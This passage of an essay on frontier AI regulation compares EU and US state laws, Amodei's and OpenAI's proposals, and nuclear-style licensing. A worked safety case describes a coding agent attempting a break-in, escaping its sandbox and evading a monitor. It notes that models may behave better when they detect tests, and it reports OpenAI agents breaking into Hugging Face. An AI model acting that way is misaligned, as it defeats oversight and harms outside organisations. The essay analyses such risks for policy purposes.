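Embedded evaluators make the biggest difference to access, which was the step that defeated competitors in 2026. A rival with 5% access to risky deployments stopped about one in 190 in the earlier illustration. Suppose an embedded team has 95% access and reports 90% of what it recognises, while the other steps stay the same:

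0.95 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.13

It would stop about one in eight, roughly 24 times as many. Increasing the last figure, the chance of a timely response, from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the share stopped to nearly one in four. METR can influence that chance only by persuading Anthropic's managers or by publishing, and a public warning may come too late if the danger begins while Anthropic is still using a model internally.

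## Approval and safety cases for frontier AI

METR can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model. A government could, but in December 2026 neither the European Union nor the three American states with frontier AI laws required developers to get approval before a release. Their laws mostly require developers to assess risks, publish their plans and report accidents.

### How close the law comes to licensing

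| Law | Whom it covers | What developers must do | When | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations | Test models, assess and reduce risks, prevent theft, report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | The European Commission, but developers don't need its approval first |
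| California (SB 53) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 | No approval required; the state can seek fines |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Much the same developers | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 | No approval required; the state can seek fines |
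| Illinois | Frontier developers | Undergo an annual audit | Audits from 2028 | The audit is a periodic check, not an approval |

The EU comes closest to licensing. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

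Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also give the European Commission a report explaining why they consider a new model's risks acceptable. The report resembles a safety case, but the developer can release the model without waiting for the Commission to accept it. The European Commission has to find a reason to intervene, whereas the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could reject Oklo's reactor application because it was incomplete.

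The EU's rules mainly concern models that reach the market, so the Commission may know little about a model that a company uses only internally. California also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state's emergency services office. In Illinois, an auditor could discover that a developer has ignored its own safety plan, but a developer that releases several models a year could sell some of them for months before the next audit.

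Both the EU and California use computing power to decide which models need attention. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but that people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. The drawback of relying on computing power is that a developer can make a model more dangerous without using much more of it, for example by finding a better training method.

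Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte hoped would get a hearing in November. The bill would require frontier developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It would also move frontier safety regulation in California, New York and Illinois to the federal level.

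### Amodei's plan to control training

In June 2026, Amodei compared frontier AI models to aircraft and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release. On 30 November, he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing five principles for legislation, some of which would apply before a model is finished.

First, developers would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Second, government agencies or organisations they license would test models for dangers involving biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or training if it posed "an unacceptable risk to the public" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Officials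 would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Third, companies would have to accept embedded evaluators.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei thinks AI could soon do this work without humans. He suggests that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The responsible agency could extend the wait, and there would be narrow exceptions for safety work. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

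The wait would slow development by less than its full length, because researchers could keep using the previous model. Suppose they work 80% as fast with the old model as with the new one:

delay = waiting period × (1 − 0.8)

A 14-day wait would then delay the next model by about three days, and a 90-day wait by 18. If the new model were so much better that researchers worked half as fast without it, the 90-day wait would delay the next model by 45 days. The rule would therefore cause the longest delays after the largest jumps in capability, when evaluators probably need the most time.

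Amodei's fifth principle would let an agency block training or deployment when a model's capabilities pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safeguards. He also considered limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, but prefers thresholds because they reward a developer for improving safety. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the second and fifth principles together as close to "a license to train". How close would depend on whether a developer could go ahead while the agency was deciding.

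### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers demonstrate their safeguards in a safety case before training continues. Its 30 November proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, would similarly require developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before going beyond each successive level of capability. It would also limit how far AI could surpass human intelligence, though this limit could rise as safety techniques improved.

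To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word (strictly, each fragment of a word) that came next. If the model always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A better model that always gives it a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5.

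OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that developers calculate perplexity in different ways, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A more basic problem is that the further training developers do after a model has learned to predict text can make it much better at hacking without improving its predictions. A threshold based only on perplexity could miss this change, so the other tests matter a great deal.

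At the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can monitor what the model is doing. Such monitoring is already getting harder. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful as models do more of their computation without writing it down (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

OpenAI's plan differs most from Amodei's in giving the government no role and not explaining what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had favoured an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems and restrict their deployment. Without an authority of some kind, competitors would have to trust or check each other's claims. OpenAI says that it often makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that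 pausing its own training in September was costly.

### A short safety case for one model

Suppose a developer wants its staff to use a new model as a programming agent for three months, during which it will carry out 100,000 tasks. The developer worries that the model will break into another organisation's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A safety case for this one danger might go as follows. (All the figures are illustrative.)

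**Claim.** The chance of a break-in during the three months is below 1%.

The argument is that a break-in requires the model to attempt one, escape its sealed test environment and evade a monitor that would otherwise stop it, and that this combination is very unlikely.

**Evidence.**

| What would have to happen | Evidence | Rate used in the case |
|---|---|---|
| The model attempts a break-in | No attempts in 30,000 test tasks | 1 in 10,000 tasks |
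| It escapes | Security experts tried to escape 300 times and failed | 1 in 100 attempts |
| It evades the monitor | The monitor missed 50 of 1,000 planted attempts | 1 in 20 escapes |

The developer can't use a rate of zero just because nothing went wrong in the tests. If the true rate were 3 in 30,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no attempts in 30,000 tasks. A cautious developer therefore uses 3 divided by the number of tests, which gives the first two rates. The expected number of break-ins is:

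100,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 0.005

This is about a 0.5% chance of a break-in, half the limit.

The weakest part of the calculation is the first rate, which assumes that the model behaves the same way in real use as in tests. Some models' written reasoning includes remarks that they seem to be in a test, and a model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass all 30,000 and still be dangerous. If it attempts a break-in once in every 1,000 real tasks, the expected number rises to 0.05, five times the limit.

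The safety case also treats the steps as independent, but a model capable enough to escape may be capable enough to hide from the monitor. If the monitor misses half the escapes instead of one in 20, the expected number of break-ins is ten times higher. If the attempt rate is also ten times higher than assumed, the expected number rises to 0.5, which means about a 39% chance of at least one break-in.

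If the developer dropped the assumption about behaviour and supposed that the model tries to break in during every task, the test environment and monitor together would have to fail no more than once in ten million attempts. With the same monitor, the security experts would need about 1.5 million failed escape attempts to support that figure, instead of 300.

### Why a valve is easier to test than a model

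The safety case for a North Sea platform also relies on tests, but engineers can use physics to predict what will happen in conditions they haven't tested. A valve that holds at twice its normal operating pressure will very probably hold at normal pressure. Nobody has an equivalent test for an AI model. A model that refuses an obvious request to hack a bank may still help when somebody divides the job into harmless-looking parts.

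Unlike a valve, an AI model may also be able to detect that engineers are observing it. Some of a model's millions of users look for wording that gets around its safeguards and share what they find. Every copy of the model has the same weakness, so a method that works once may work thousands of times within hours.

Past experience is also less useful for assessing AI models. An engineer can consult decades of records on similar valves, but a developer may replace its model within months, and the new model may behave differently.

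The contrast is only partial. An offshore engineer's estimate of whether leaking gas will ignite can be badly wrong. The environment that contains an AI model, meanwhile, is ordinary engineering that people can inspect and attack. Safety cases that depend mostly on containment are therefore more convincing than ones that depend on the model's good behaviour, as long as the containment is set up properly. In Anthropic's tests, setup mistakes left a way out. Containment also helps much less once customers run the model on their own computers.

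Better methods for examining a model's internal workings could eventually provide evidence that doesn't depend on its behaviour. Amodei includes such methods among the things that determine whether people keep control of AI.

### Money, staff and delay

The draft Great American AI Act, from which the FRONTIER Act came, would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*). This money, about a tenth of the NRC's budget, would pay for testing and voluntary standards, so it doesn't indicate what a licensing authority would cost.

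Assessors' fees would probably be small by the industry's standards. If ten people reviewed a model for 60 eight-hour days, their 4,800 hours of work would cost about $1.6 million at the NRC's standard hourly rate. AI experts might cost several times as much, but even $10 million would matter little to a company with billions in revenue.

Making models safer takes far more staff than reviewing them. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to work on safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees are following. They have fixed over 18,000 security problems. OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects while it worked on security. These efforts are more like North Sea operators' spending on refuges and valves than their spending on paperwork.

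Delay may be the biggest drawback. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, though smaller research projects continued. OpenAI calls the competitive disadvantage from its September pause "real" but doesn't quantify it.

### Could a government do this well?

An AI regulator would struggle to hire people who know as much as the developers. Amodei proposes licensing outside testers, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to set standards for these testers and ensure they have enough funding and access. The blogger thezvi supports compulsory risk reports but asks who would audit them, and thinks a willing company could game them fairly easily. He says Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and another that it follows in practice.

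Requiring the developer to prove its case helps with this problem. An assessor who can't find the flaw in a model can still notice that the developer has tested it only 300 times. But the assessor has to know what counts as good evidence, and experts don't yet agree on that for the most dangerous capabilities.

Approval may also be too slow. Recent NRC reviews that counted as fast took 14 to 18 months, and by then an AI model would be out of date. Belfield argued that oversight would be manageable because only a few companies train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. They now release models more often, but many are refinements of earlier ones, so a developer could reuse most of the previous safety case, as offshore operators do when they revise theirs.

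Critics also suspect the large developers of wanting rules that protect them from smaller competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas the debate about AI is public. That is partly true, but the public learned about a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress only because somebody leaked it in October 2026. One of the company's lobbyists promised to revise the bill. Exempting smaller developers, as California does with its main duties, is a better protection than public debate.

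President Trump argues that strict rules would let China catch up. Amodei would reduce this risk by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres, and protecting American models from theft and copying (InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026)). Amodei's argument is stronger if those measures work. Suppose the American lead is four months and each new model has to wait 90 days before helping with the next. If that wait delayed each model by 18 days and nothing slowed China down, the lead would disappear after about seven models. If it delayed each model by 45 days, the lead would disappear after three.

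Others think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026)). Amodei thinks a ban or pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian governments might build such systems first.

Neither approach is likely to become federal law soon. In March 2026 the White House opposed creating a new federal body to write rules for AI, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive legislation. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects Trump's administration to veto anything they pass.
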